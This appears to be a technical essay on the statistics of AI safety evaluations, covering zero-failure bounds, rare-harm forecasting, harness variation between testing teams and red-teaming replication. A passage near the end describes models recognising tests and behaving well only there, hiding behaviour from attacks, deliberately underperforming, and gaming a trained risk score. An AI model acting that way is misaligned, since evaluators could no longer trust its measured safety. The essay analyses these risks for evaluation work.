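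Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni and gives the same protection against false alarms. With twenty tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026) used it to correct for all 36 pairwise comparisons of nine models ranked by their scores on MMLU, a large general-knowledge test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. A team that only wants to choose areas for closer study can use the looser Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, in a set of 40 model comparisons, all significant differences larger than about 5 points remained significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, whereas Bonferroni roughly doubled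 the sample that each comparison needed.

These corrections reduce false alarms but make tests miss more real problems, so a safety team shouldn't apply them automatically. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it passes all twenty tests, and each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a model that is too dangerous in its area. A model that is too dangerous in even one area then has at most a 5% chance of release, without any correction. However, if each test has an 80% chance of passing a safe model and the tests are independent, only about 1% of safe models will pass all twenty. To raise that to 80%, each test would need about a 98.9% chance of passing a safe model, which takes roughly 2.5 times as many trials.

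## What a test with no observed failures can show

The normal formula doesn't work when a model gives no harmful answers. The observed share is zero, so the estimated standard error is also zero, and the formula gives a range of 0% ± 0 whether the team ran 5 trials or 5,000. To find out how high the true rate could still be, the team has to calculate how often a dangerous model would pass the test by luck.

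### The rule of three

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − p and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact method still works here, and its 95% upper bound is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

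p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) brought it to doctors' attention. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 patients. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The table uses the exact formula.

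| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound | Claim supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.95% | 7.5% | Fewer than 1 in 20 requests like these get a harmful answer |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.5% | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.88% | Fewer than 1 in 174 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.15% | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

A perfect score on the 520 requests in AdvBench is therefore compatible with more than 5,000 harmful answers per million similar requests.

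As in acceptance sampling, a test that allows no failures can reject safe models. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 request in 10,000 is ten times safer than the limit in the last row, but it has only a 74% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure would raise its chance of passing to 92%, but the team would need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim.

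The bound assumes independent trials and a perfect grader. If the 520 requests are 52 groups of ten rewordings, and the model always treats rewordings alike, the team has effectively run 52 trials and the bound rises to 5.6%. Most groups are less uniform, and the design effect roughly estimates how much the grouping reduces the effective number of trials. If the grader recognises only 80% of harmful answers, the team must divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.57% to 0.72%.

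A Bayesian evaluator can estimate the probability of failure from a test with no failures, but the estimate depends heavily on her starting belief, or prior. If she treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, her average estimate after 520 clean trials is 1/522, or 0.19%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, gives about half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing the prior on existing knowledge, partly because standard priors can disagree in this way. It also warns that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate may distort later calculations. For example, a team that ranks models by their upper bounds would rate one with 59 clean trials as nearly nine times as dangerous as one with 520, even though neither has failed.

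### How far a clean result should shift the odds

Kaur asks how much a clean result should move someone who is undecided between two particular rates. In her main example, the model gives harmful answers either at rate p or at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean test at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

Λ₀ = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds. With 520 trials and p = 1%, Λ₀ is 0.073, so a person who began at even odds should favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. With p = 0.1%, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the odds are only 1.3 to 1. A test with no failures is weaker evidence about rarer harms because the model would probably have passed at either rate.

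If the test instead produces exactly one harmful answer, the ratio is

Λ₁ = 2 · ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ⁻¹

The 2 appears because a harmful answer is twice as likely at rate p as at p/2. The next table follows Kaur's calculations for 520 trials, with her figures converted from bits of information to odds.

| Higher rate p | Chance that a model at rate p passes cleanly | Shift in the odds from a clean test | Shift from exactly one harmful answer | Clean trials needed for a tenfold shift |
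|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 times towards p/2 | 6.8 times towards p/2 | 458 |
| 0.5% | 7.4% | 3.7 times towards p/2 | 1.8 times towards p/2 | 918 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 times towards p/2 | 1.5 times towards p | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 times towards p/2 | 1.9 times towards p | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 times towards p/2 | 2.0 times towards p | 460,514 |

Multiplying the odds of the higher rate by τ takes approximately −2 ln(τ)/p trials with no failures. Kaur assumes that a team can afford at most 100,000 independent trials, and in her main calculation she counts a clean result as informative if it at least halves those odds. By that standard, even 100,000 clean trials are uninformative when p is below about 1 in 72,000. She doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, since nobody has measured the rates.

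The limit of 1 in 72,000 depends on the choices behind it. Requiring a tenfold shift raises it to about 1 in 22,000. Comparing p with a rate of practically zero, instead of with p/2, halves the number of trials needed. A grader that also counts borderline answers raises p and may make a rare harm testable, but the claim then covers borderline answers as well.

Kaur also calculates the failure rate at which one failure in n trials and no failures in n trials are equally strong evidence. For a comparison of p with p/2, that rate is about ln(2)/n, which for 520 trials is 0.13%, or 1 in 750. A single failure is stronger evidence below that rate, and a test with no failures is stronger above it. Kaur presents the latter result as a correction to critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

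When p is above about 0.27%, one failure in 520 trials is itself evidence for the lower rate. A model with a 1% failure rate would produce about five failures on average, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so a single failure is fewer than expected at either rate. A result of no failures outweighs a single failure here only in the sense that it is stronger evidence for the lower rate. A developer can't use it to cancel out a failure that someone has already found and can reproduce, because that failure still shows what the model can do.

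Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec, a security company. Its mathematics is elementary, as she says, and anyone can check it with a calculator. She assumes the harm rates, so her calculations show what a test of a given size could establish at each rate, but not what a real model's rate is.

### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation requires critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

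In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first few fixes. A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures suggested that the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear. Frequent bugs appear first, so each further gain in reliability takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini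 cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A Bayesian calculation doesn't get around the shortage of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no opinion and watches a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

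If a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer who began with no strong belief about its reliability can give it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer has to watch the system run that long without failing or be nearly convinced of its reliability before the test starts.

Engineers have also tried to multiply small probabilities together. If two programs fail independently, each on 1 input in 10,000, both fail on 1 input in 100 million. But in experiments, separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the second program fails on a tenth of the inputs that the first fails on, both fail on 1 input in 100,000, a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent. Estimating this overlap directly requires as much testing as estimating the joint failure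 rate. An AI developer who relies on both a model's refusals and a separate filter has the same problem, because a request disguised well enough to get past one may also get past the other.

Aviation relies on evidence about how engineers built the software. The certification guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini discuss set no numerical limit on software errors, because their drafters concluded that no available method gave trustworthy figures. The guidelines instead prescribe good development practice and documentation. Engineers can also keep designs simple, change them in small steps and isolate the critical functions. These are sensible ways to prevent failures, but a regulator can't calculate a failure rate from compliance with them.

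Past successes add only modest confidence. If a development method has worked in all ten attempts, and the observer initially considered every success rate equally likely, the chance that it works next time is 11/12.

The British nuclear guidelines of the time limited how reliable anyone could claim software to be. Designers could never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for each time a safety system had to act. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support a claim of that size at 95% confidence. If the plant as a whole had to be safer, its designers needed separate safety mechanisms.

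In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject and found their message still valid. Users of IEC 61508, a major industrial safety standard, still hadn't agreed what failure rate they could claim for a system developed using its recommended practices. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. What a team can show depends on the system and on how much evidence the team can collect.

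Faster computers have made long simulated tests easier to run, but Littlewood and Strigini note that the main doubt is then about the test harness and the method of judging whether each output is correct. Evaluators of language models can likewise run many requests in parallel. To bound a harm rate at one in a billion, they would need three billion answers, all harmless. Even a grader that raised a false alarm only once in 10,000 answers would flag 300,000 of them for people to check.

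### Searching for failures

A team can reduce the number of trials by looking for failures where they are likely, for example by having experts attack the model or by using software to optimise prompts. Kaur's likelihood ratio also applies if each attack campaign counts as one trial. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. An acceptable model is then nine times as likely as a dangerous one to withstand it, so withstanding it multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by nine. With a fixed set of prompts, the same shift would take about 4,400 trials without a failure at p = 0.1%.

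A high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough, however. If the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, five independent failed campaigns shift the odds less than one campaign of the better kind. To measure the 90% success rate, a team needs a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and must assume that the new model would be about as easy to break. Measuring the rate for acceptable models is even harder, because the team must first know that a model is acceptable. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and few developers measure either rate.

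A search also doesn't show how often failures will happen in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it explores the wrong kind of attack.

Importance sampling is one way to estimate a failure rate from a deliberate search for failures. Testers include more risky requests than would occur in real use, then give each result less weight to compensate. For example, if 1 real request in 100,000 belongs to a risky kind and the model fails on 20 out of 1,000 of these, that kind contributes about 1 failure per 5 million requests. Ordinary sampling would need millions of trials to find even one. But the calculation depends on knowing how common the risky kind is and on having found every kind that contributes much to the total. *Training Agents to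 Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) adds that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to learn from requests that haven't yet caused a failure. A model that refuses a request once may still comply 1 time in 10,000. The researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, if the harmful output is a specific sentence, by calculating it from the probability the model assigns to each successive word.

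They then convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) suggests that the highest score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 requests, and the line puts the riskiest request in 100 at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 at 10⁻⁴. The number of decimal places falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the line is straight, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. The team would expect the worst of 100,000 requests to produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, even if it had never seen a harmful answer.

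Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the misses could be very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

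Most of these forecasts were of the probability that a model would produce one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether any request would succeed more than half the time. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding where to test further, but they are a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

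Small risks add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The method can also forecast this combined risk.

The extrapolation is reliable only if the line stays straight far beyond the data and the test includes the kinds of request that will turn out to be riskiest. Schwarzer and Niekum show how the second condition can fail. If 1 prompt in 100 million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred. If those prompts are unlike the rest, the scores of ordinary prompts can't be used to predict the failures.

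They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried, in one of the worse cases by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had generated their requests artificially, and the requests for each substance may have been too alike to contain such surprises. The models in the newer study were fairly small and the harm was mild, but the forecast made all of them look safer than they were.

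Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the forecast is more accurate. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error to about a third. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most about a thousandfold increase in requests, whereas widely used models handle billions of requests a day. They also assumed that real requests come from the same distribution as the test. They suggest updating the forecast with real requests after release, which would make that assumption more likely to hold. But a failure could then occur before the forecast gives a warning.

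### The conditions of the test

A test with no observed failures limits the harm rate only for requests like those tested, and only if the model still behaves as it did during the test. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request in English but complies with every one in Welsh. A million English trials with no failures would put the upper bound at 3 in a million, but the true rate for dangerous requests in Welsh would be 100%. Kaur points out that such a test places no limit on the harm rate in real use without some assumption connecting the two.

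Kaur compared the test requests in AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. But most people who use chatbots aren't attacking them, so this doesn't show how much the test requests differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

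The problem is more serious if the model can detect that it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of test requests and behaves perfectly on those, only the other 10% are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate after 520 clean trials is 5.7% instead of 0.57%. If it recognises them all, the trials give no bound. The evaluator usually doesn't know what share the model recognises and can't find out by running more trials of the same kind. Searching and extrapolating also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that hides its behaviour may withstand every attack and show low elicitation probabilities throughout.

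Tests of ability can also understate what a model can do if testers give it poor tools or instructions. In *CyberSecEval 2*, a test of hacking skills, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Another team then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this example to argue that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but more trials still can't make up for poor tools or instructions.

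Barnett and Thiergart treat misuse by people as a partial exception, because evaluators need to find only what an attacker could find. Evaluators may also have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, though they lose much of that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters. For a model acting on its own, evaluators have to worry about abilities that no human has managed to bring out. They can make deliberate underperformance harder by fine-tuning the model on examples of the dangerous task, but only for tasks that people already know how to do.

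A failed attempt to elicit an ability can be evidence that the model lacks it. If a team's methods have brought out the ability in 19 of 20 comparable models known to have it, their failure on the next model is good evidence that the ability is absent. But if nobody has tried the methods on a model known to have the ability, the attempt could just as easily have failed because of the team's methods.

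## Spreading the tests so that another team gets the same result

If a team wants its range to cover another team's result as well, it has to find out which parts of its setup affect the score and vary them on purpose, as engineers vary the operators in a gauge study.

### Where differences between teams come from

Some of the difference is due to chance, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a request on one trial and comply on the next. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices). An AI judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got answers with different labels.

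For Llama 3.1 8B, the model Larsen studied most closely, a single trial matched the majority of all 20 trials for 92.5% of requests. The majority of three trials matched it for 95.1%, and the majority of ten for 97.8%. When Larsen held the temperature fixed, a single trial matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. All these percentages are somewhat too high, because the single trial is one of those used to determine the majority. If a model refuses a request exactly half the time, a trial picked from a set of five will match that set's majority about 69% of the time, but it does not help predict a sixth trial. The four models have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether much larger ones are as inconsistent.

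Mislabelling one request in 13 affects an overall rate less, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Llama complied fully in 5.9% of its answers. With one answer per request on the same 876 requests, random variation in the answers would give that rate a standard error of at most 0.8 percentage points. One answer per request is therefore enough to estimate the overall rate on those requests, but it is a poor way to find out which of them the model will comply with.

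Lowering the temperature to zero doesn't remove chance entirely. At that setting, Llama gave exactly the same text with all five seeds for 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. Larsen suspects that tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors cause the variation. For 9 of the 154 requests to which Qwen gave five identical answers, the judge didn't give all five the same label.

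Teams also word their prompts differently, even when they use the same questions. An international network of government AI institutes, from nine countries and the European Union, varied the wording in its third joint exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's success rate on 79 hacking tasks fell from 67.5% to about 62% with either of two kinds of extra instructions about how to reason. A second model's rate fell from 56.5% to 55.6% with one kind and to 50.8% with the other. When the researchers analysed all the settings together, the effect of wording was not statistically significant, so some of these drops may be due to chance.

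When an outcome is rare, the choice of grader can greatly change its measured rate. Larsen had two AI judges label the same 35,005 answers from two of the models. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers, mostly obvious refusals, but one judge found full compliance in 5.6% of the answers and the other in 8.3%, about 50% more.

AI judges disagreed with people more often when Seah and colleagues tested how agents handle fraud and sensitive data. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and another on 23% to 41%. The judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) mentioned such inconsistencies when they introduced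 another joint test, on how agents leak data during ordinary use. Graders may also follow different rules, as METR's three ways of scoring cheating showed.

The rest of the harness can have a larger effect than any of these. On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which favours no developer, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context (the text available to it as it works). The first score measures how well Astra does under conditions common to all models, and the second measures how well it does with its developer's own tools, so their average would not measure either.

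Some harness effects are mistakes that a second team would reproduce if it used the same materials. In one of the network's hacking tasks, the instructions mentioned a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was actually named encrypt.py, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another, the test environment couldn't fetch a file that opened normally in a web browser, which probably explains why both models failed all ten attempts.

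Teams also differ in how hard they work at elicitation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, compared what eight developers reported about their methods for models released in 2025. Anthropic reported results from five attempts per question in a virology test, OpenAI from 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, and Google DeepMind from 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Such differences can easily dominate a result, as in the comparison of attacks on Llama 2, where one attack got a single try per request and the other got 392.

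Two teams may use the same model name but test different versions, because the developer has changed the model behind its interface. Companies that host the same open model may also set different limits on input length, or store the model's parameters less exactly to save memory. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that such differences can be hard to detect from average scores. It recommends running a few test items first and investigating any large gap between the results and those the developer published.

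A team can also rerun some items at the end of an evaluation to check whether the model has changed. But with 200 trials at the start, 200 at the end and a success rate near 40%, a simple comparison would reliably detect only changes well above 10 percentage points.

### The error of an average over several harnesses

Variation between harnesses can go into the same kind of formula as chance. Let p be the average success rate over all the harnesses that competent teams might use. Each harness shifts the rate up or down, and τ is the standard deviation of those shifts. If a team spreads n trials evenly over H harnesses, the average of the H shifts has a variance of τ²/H. The trials add their usual sampling variance, so

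variance of the average = τ²/H + p(1−p)/n

Suppose the success rate is 40%, the team has 600 trials, and τ is 6 points. The standard error from sampling is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 600), or 2 points. With one harness, the total standard error is √(6² + 2²), or 6.3 points. With four harnesses and 150 trials on each, it is √(6²/4 + 2²), or 3.6 points.

| Harnesses | Standard error with 600 trials in all | Standard error with 60,000 trials in all | Relative error in the estimate of τ |
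|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 points | 6.0 points | No estimate possible |
| 2 | 4.7 points | 4.2 points | 71% |
| 4 | 3.6 points | 3.0 points | 41% |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 1.9 points | 24% |

Running 100 times as many trials on one harness therefore reduces the standard error by only 0.3 points. These figures apply to a claim that is meant to hold across harnesses. If the team claims only to know the success rate on its own harness, its standard error is 2 points with 600 trials.

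The main cost of more harnesses is engineering. An engineer has to build or adapt each one, connect the tools and read enough transcripts to find the faults. The survey-sampling rule for choosing between new items and repeated answers also works here. The most economical number of trials per harness is

√( (cost of a harness / cost of a trial) × p(1−p)/τ² )

In the example, p(1−p)/τ² is 0.24/0.0036, or about 67. If a new harness uses as much of the budget as about 340 trials, the best number of trials on each harness is 150. If it uses as much as 5,000 trials, the team should build fewer harnesses and run about 580 trials on each.

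Four harnesses also give a poor estimate of τ, the standard deviation of the shifts between harnesses. By the approximation that Belz uses, the standard error of the estimate is τ/√(2(H−1)), which is 41% of τ with four harnesses. If the shifts follow a normal curve and four of them have a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% interval for τ runs from 3.4 to 22 points. Sampling error, which the table's last column leaves out, makes the estimate even worse.

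The team has to widen its range to allow for this. If it knew τ in advance, its 95% range would be ± 7.1 points (1.96 × 3.6). If it has to estimate the spread from the four scores, the multiplier rises to 3.18 and the range to ± 11.5 points.

Belz recommends measuring repeatability before changing the setup, to establish how much results vary when the setup stays the same. In the example, the scores on the four harnesses would typically have a standard deviation of about 7.2 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4 points, because each score comes from only 150 trials. Differences between the harnesses contribute √(7.2² − 4²), or 6 points.

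The formula assumes that the team's harnesses differ from one another as much as other teams' harnesses would, but four versions written by the same engineer probably all reflect her habits. If the correlation between their shifts is 0.5, the standard error with four harnesses is 5.1 points instead of 3.6. Borrowing one harness from another institution may therefore help more than writing two new ones.

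The team also has to decide whether to use the same items on every harness. Suppose half of the variance in the results comes from differences in item difficulty. With 150 different items on each of the four harnesses, the sampling error of the average is 2 points. Using the same 150 items on all four raises it to 3.2 points, because the test then covers fewer items. But it also makes the harnesses easier to compare, because the standard error of the difference between two of them falls from 5.7 to 4 points.

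Shared items can also show whether a harness helps with all tasks or only some. Similarly, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes how splitting the variance into components can show that an apparent difference between agents is really an interaction between agents and tasks.

Sampling some kinds of variation takes much less work than building a new harness. For each trial, a team can choose at random from several wordings of the instructions. It can also have a second judge label the answers it already has.

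### When the model itself is inconsistent

At Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied how consistently AI agents behave. The study first covered 14 models and now covers 15. One of its twelve metrics is the consistency of outcomes, which is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

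Two agents with the same success rate can have very different consistency scores. An agent that always completes the same 70% of tasks and fails the others has a consistency of 1, while an agent with a 70% chance of completing each task has a consistency of 0.16. Like the model that always got the same 160 questions right, the first agent would get the same result if the team ran the test again, and its developer knows which tasks to work on.

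The metric depends on the number of runs. With K runs per task, chance raises the expected score by 4p(1−p)/K. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs, which would give the second agent an average score of 0.33 instead of 0.16. Another team should therefore use the same number of runs or correct for the difference.

They also measured whether the agents could cope with changed conditions and predict their own failures. Accuracy rose steadily in models released from early 2024 to late 2025, but overall reliability improved only a little. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds that agents often dealt well with failed tools but could still fail when a request was worded differently. The researchers also found that one benchmark's answer key marked some correct answers as wrong, which made agents look overconfident.

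The researchers say these findings are preliminary and based on few benchmarks. The models they tested are also no longer the newest. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a more capable model needs fewer repeated runs.

### When several teams tested the same model

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in late 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore first got 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. When the teams shared their code and transcripts, they found that they had extracted the final answers differently and had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

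If the published margins are standard errors, the remaining gap of 1.6 points between the US and the UK is about twice its standard error. The final agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had fixed their results before comparing them. Teams that compare results before they finish tend to look for mistakes in the outlier, as physicists may have done when measuring the speed of light. Members of the network discussed registering their methods in advance for future tests.

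On SQuAD2.0, a test of reading comprehension, the teams deliberately prompted the model differently. The UK gave it basic instructions without worked examples and got an F1 score of 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US told the model to reason step by step, spent more time improving the instructions and got 82.7. The US and UK results differ by 9.4 points, about 19 times their combined standard error of 0.5.

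The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.7 points, close to the 6 points in the earlier example. If these teams were a random sample of all competent teams, the estimated average score across all such teams would be 77.8, with a 95% range of ± 11.7 points. Each team alone would have reported a range of less than ± 1 point. The test is old and easy, but the example shows that a team that knows only its own setup can badly underestimate the variation between teams.

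Later joint tests are less informative about agreement between teams. In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia began with the same temperature, tools, token limit and number of attempts. Each team then varied different settings. Seah and colleagues analysed the results together and didn't compare the teams' scores in the main report. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success, and most settings had no significant effect.

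The exception was temperature, which affected one of the two models. On the 79 hacking tasks, that model's average score fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. It is Model E in the detailed analysis but Model F in the summary of key findings, so a team that relied on the summary would expect the wrong model to be sensitive to temperature.

In the part of the exercise on fraud and sensitive data, Singapore ran the main tests for all the languages, and the other teams mainly translated tasks and checked answers. This division of work helped test the graders but not the harness. The American and British institutes also both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), they ran "separate but complementary tests", so neither institute's work was a replication of the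 other's.

### Standard conditions or the model's best performance

Teams that use the same harness will get more similar results, but the harness may suit some models badly and cause false negatives for them. Tuning the setup to each model reduces that risk, but the result then depends on the team's skill and effort.

In the network's third exercise, for example, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. But AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in simulated network attacks. Applying a limit of 5 million tokens to both groups of models would therefore hold back only the stronger group.

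The network's guidance separates how evaluators score answers from how they get the model to produce them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the goal. A team should keep the prompt fixed if it wants to know whether a particular prompt works better with one model than another, and adapt the prompt to the model if it wants to know the most a model can do.

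This follows a principle the network's members had already agreed on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* calls for tests that others can in principle repeat. It also allows evaluators to aim for either the best performance or realistic use, depending on their objective. It leaves open which elicitation work to prioritise on a limited budget. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice have less choice because, as the Future of Life Institute notes, the code requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match the abilities of likely misusers.

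Tuning can also inflate the score. Suppose a team tries ten setups on 150 items each, and every setup has a true success rate of 40%. The best score will be about 6 points too high on average, because the team has picked the luckiest result. To avoid this, the network recommends using separate items for tuning and for the final score. As a rule of thumb, evaluators should use 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, plus a few others for initial exploration.

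With 600 items, that leaves roughly 120 to 180 for the final test. At a success rate of 40%, the standard error is between 3.7 and 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2 for all 600 items. The network says that the absolute number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so a team with a large set can keep a larger share for the final test.

Even with separate items, a team that tries more harnesses will usually find a better one. If harnesses differ with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of four is on average about 6 points better than the typical harness, and the best of ten about 9 points better. Two honest teams can therefore report different maximums because one had more time. The formula for the error of an average over harnesses doesn't apply to a maximum.

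A team can reduce the conflict by reporting two results, as the ARC Prize Foundation did for Astra. The result under standard conditions is better for comparing models, while the result after tuning is better for judging whether a model might exceed a risk threshold, although it may still underestimate the model's ability. For the tuned result, the team can standardise the effort instead of the prompt, for example by specifying 40 hours of work by two engineers, a common set of tuning items and ten attempts per task. If another team repeated this procedure and reached a similar score with a different prompt, this would be better evidence about the model's ability than two runs with the same prompt.

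### Why expert red-teaming is hard to repeat

The network's guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, which is much harder to standardise than a set of questions. An expert chooses each attempt after reading the model's last answer, so two experts can soon follow different lines of attack. They also bring different knowledge. Even the same expert can't repeat the exercise under the original conditions, because she remembers what worked. If the developer fixes the weaknesses she found, a second team will be attacking a different model.

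A developer could pay for several campaigns and count each as one trial, as Kaur does. But even if four teams with the same time and access all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such team would succeed is still 53%. Few developers could afford enough campaigns to bring that bound below 5%.

Individual findings are much easier to replicate. If the first team recorded its attack and can share it, a second team can run it again on the same version of the model. If the attack works in 30 of 100 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 21% to 40%. Another grader can check the same answers. If the attack no longer works on a newer version, the original finding may still have been correct.

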